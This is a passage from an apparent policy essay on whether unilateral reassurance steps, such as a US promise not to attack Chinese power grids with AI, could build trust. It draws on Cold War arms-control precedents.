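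The strategy could also fail because of its timing. Bidgood and Revill found that unilateral steps may do better when weapons development has levelled off. In 1985 the United States was working on a new generation of nuclear weapons and ignored the Soviet pause, but the 1991 cuts came after both countries had finished modernising. AI development is not close to levelling off in either the United States or China. The 1991 cuts also came after the two governments had cooperated closely during the Gulf War. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will interpret such steps correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists, which is discouraging for governments that hope to use the steps to create trust.

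The discloser's other policies also affect whether a promise reassures. If Washington tightened chip limits in the same week that it promised not to attack Chinese power grids, Beijing might reasonably give more weight to the chip limits. The promise also would not reassure Chinese officials whose main fear was an AI-designed missile defence.

Finally, a government may be unprepared for its reassurance to succeed. Clinton St. Quarterly cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's account of why the thaw of 1963 stalled. The Soviet Union began making its own proposals, and the United States had to respond or spoil the new mood. But West Germany complained, an election was approaching, and the Kennedy administration did not want to go much further. If China answered the power grid package by proposing a ban on all AI attacks on civilian infrastructure, American officials would need to know whether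 they could accept. A quick refusal would repeat the American mistake over the troop ceiling in 1955.
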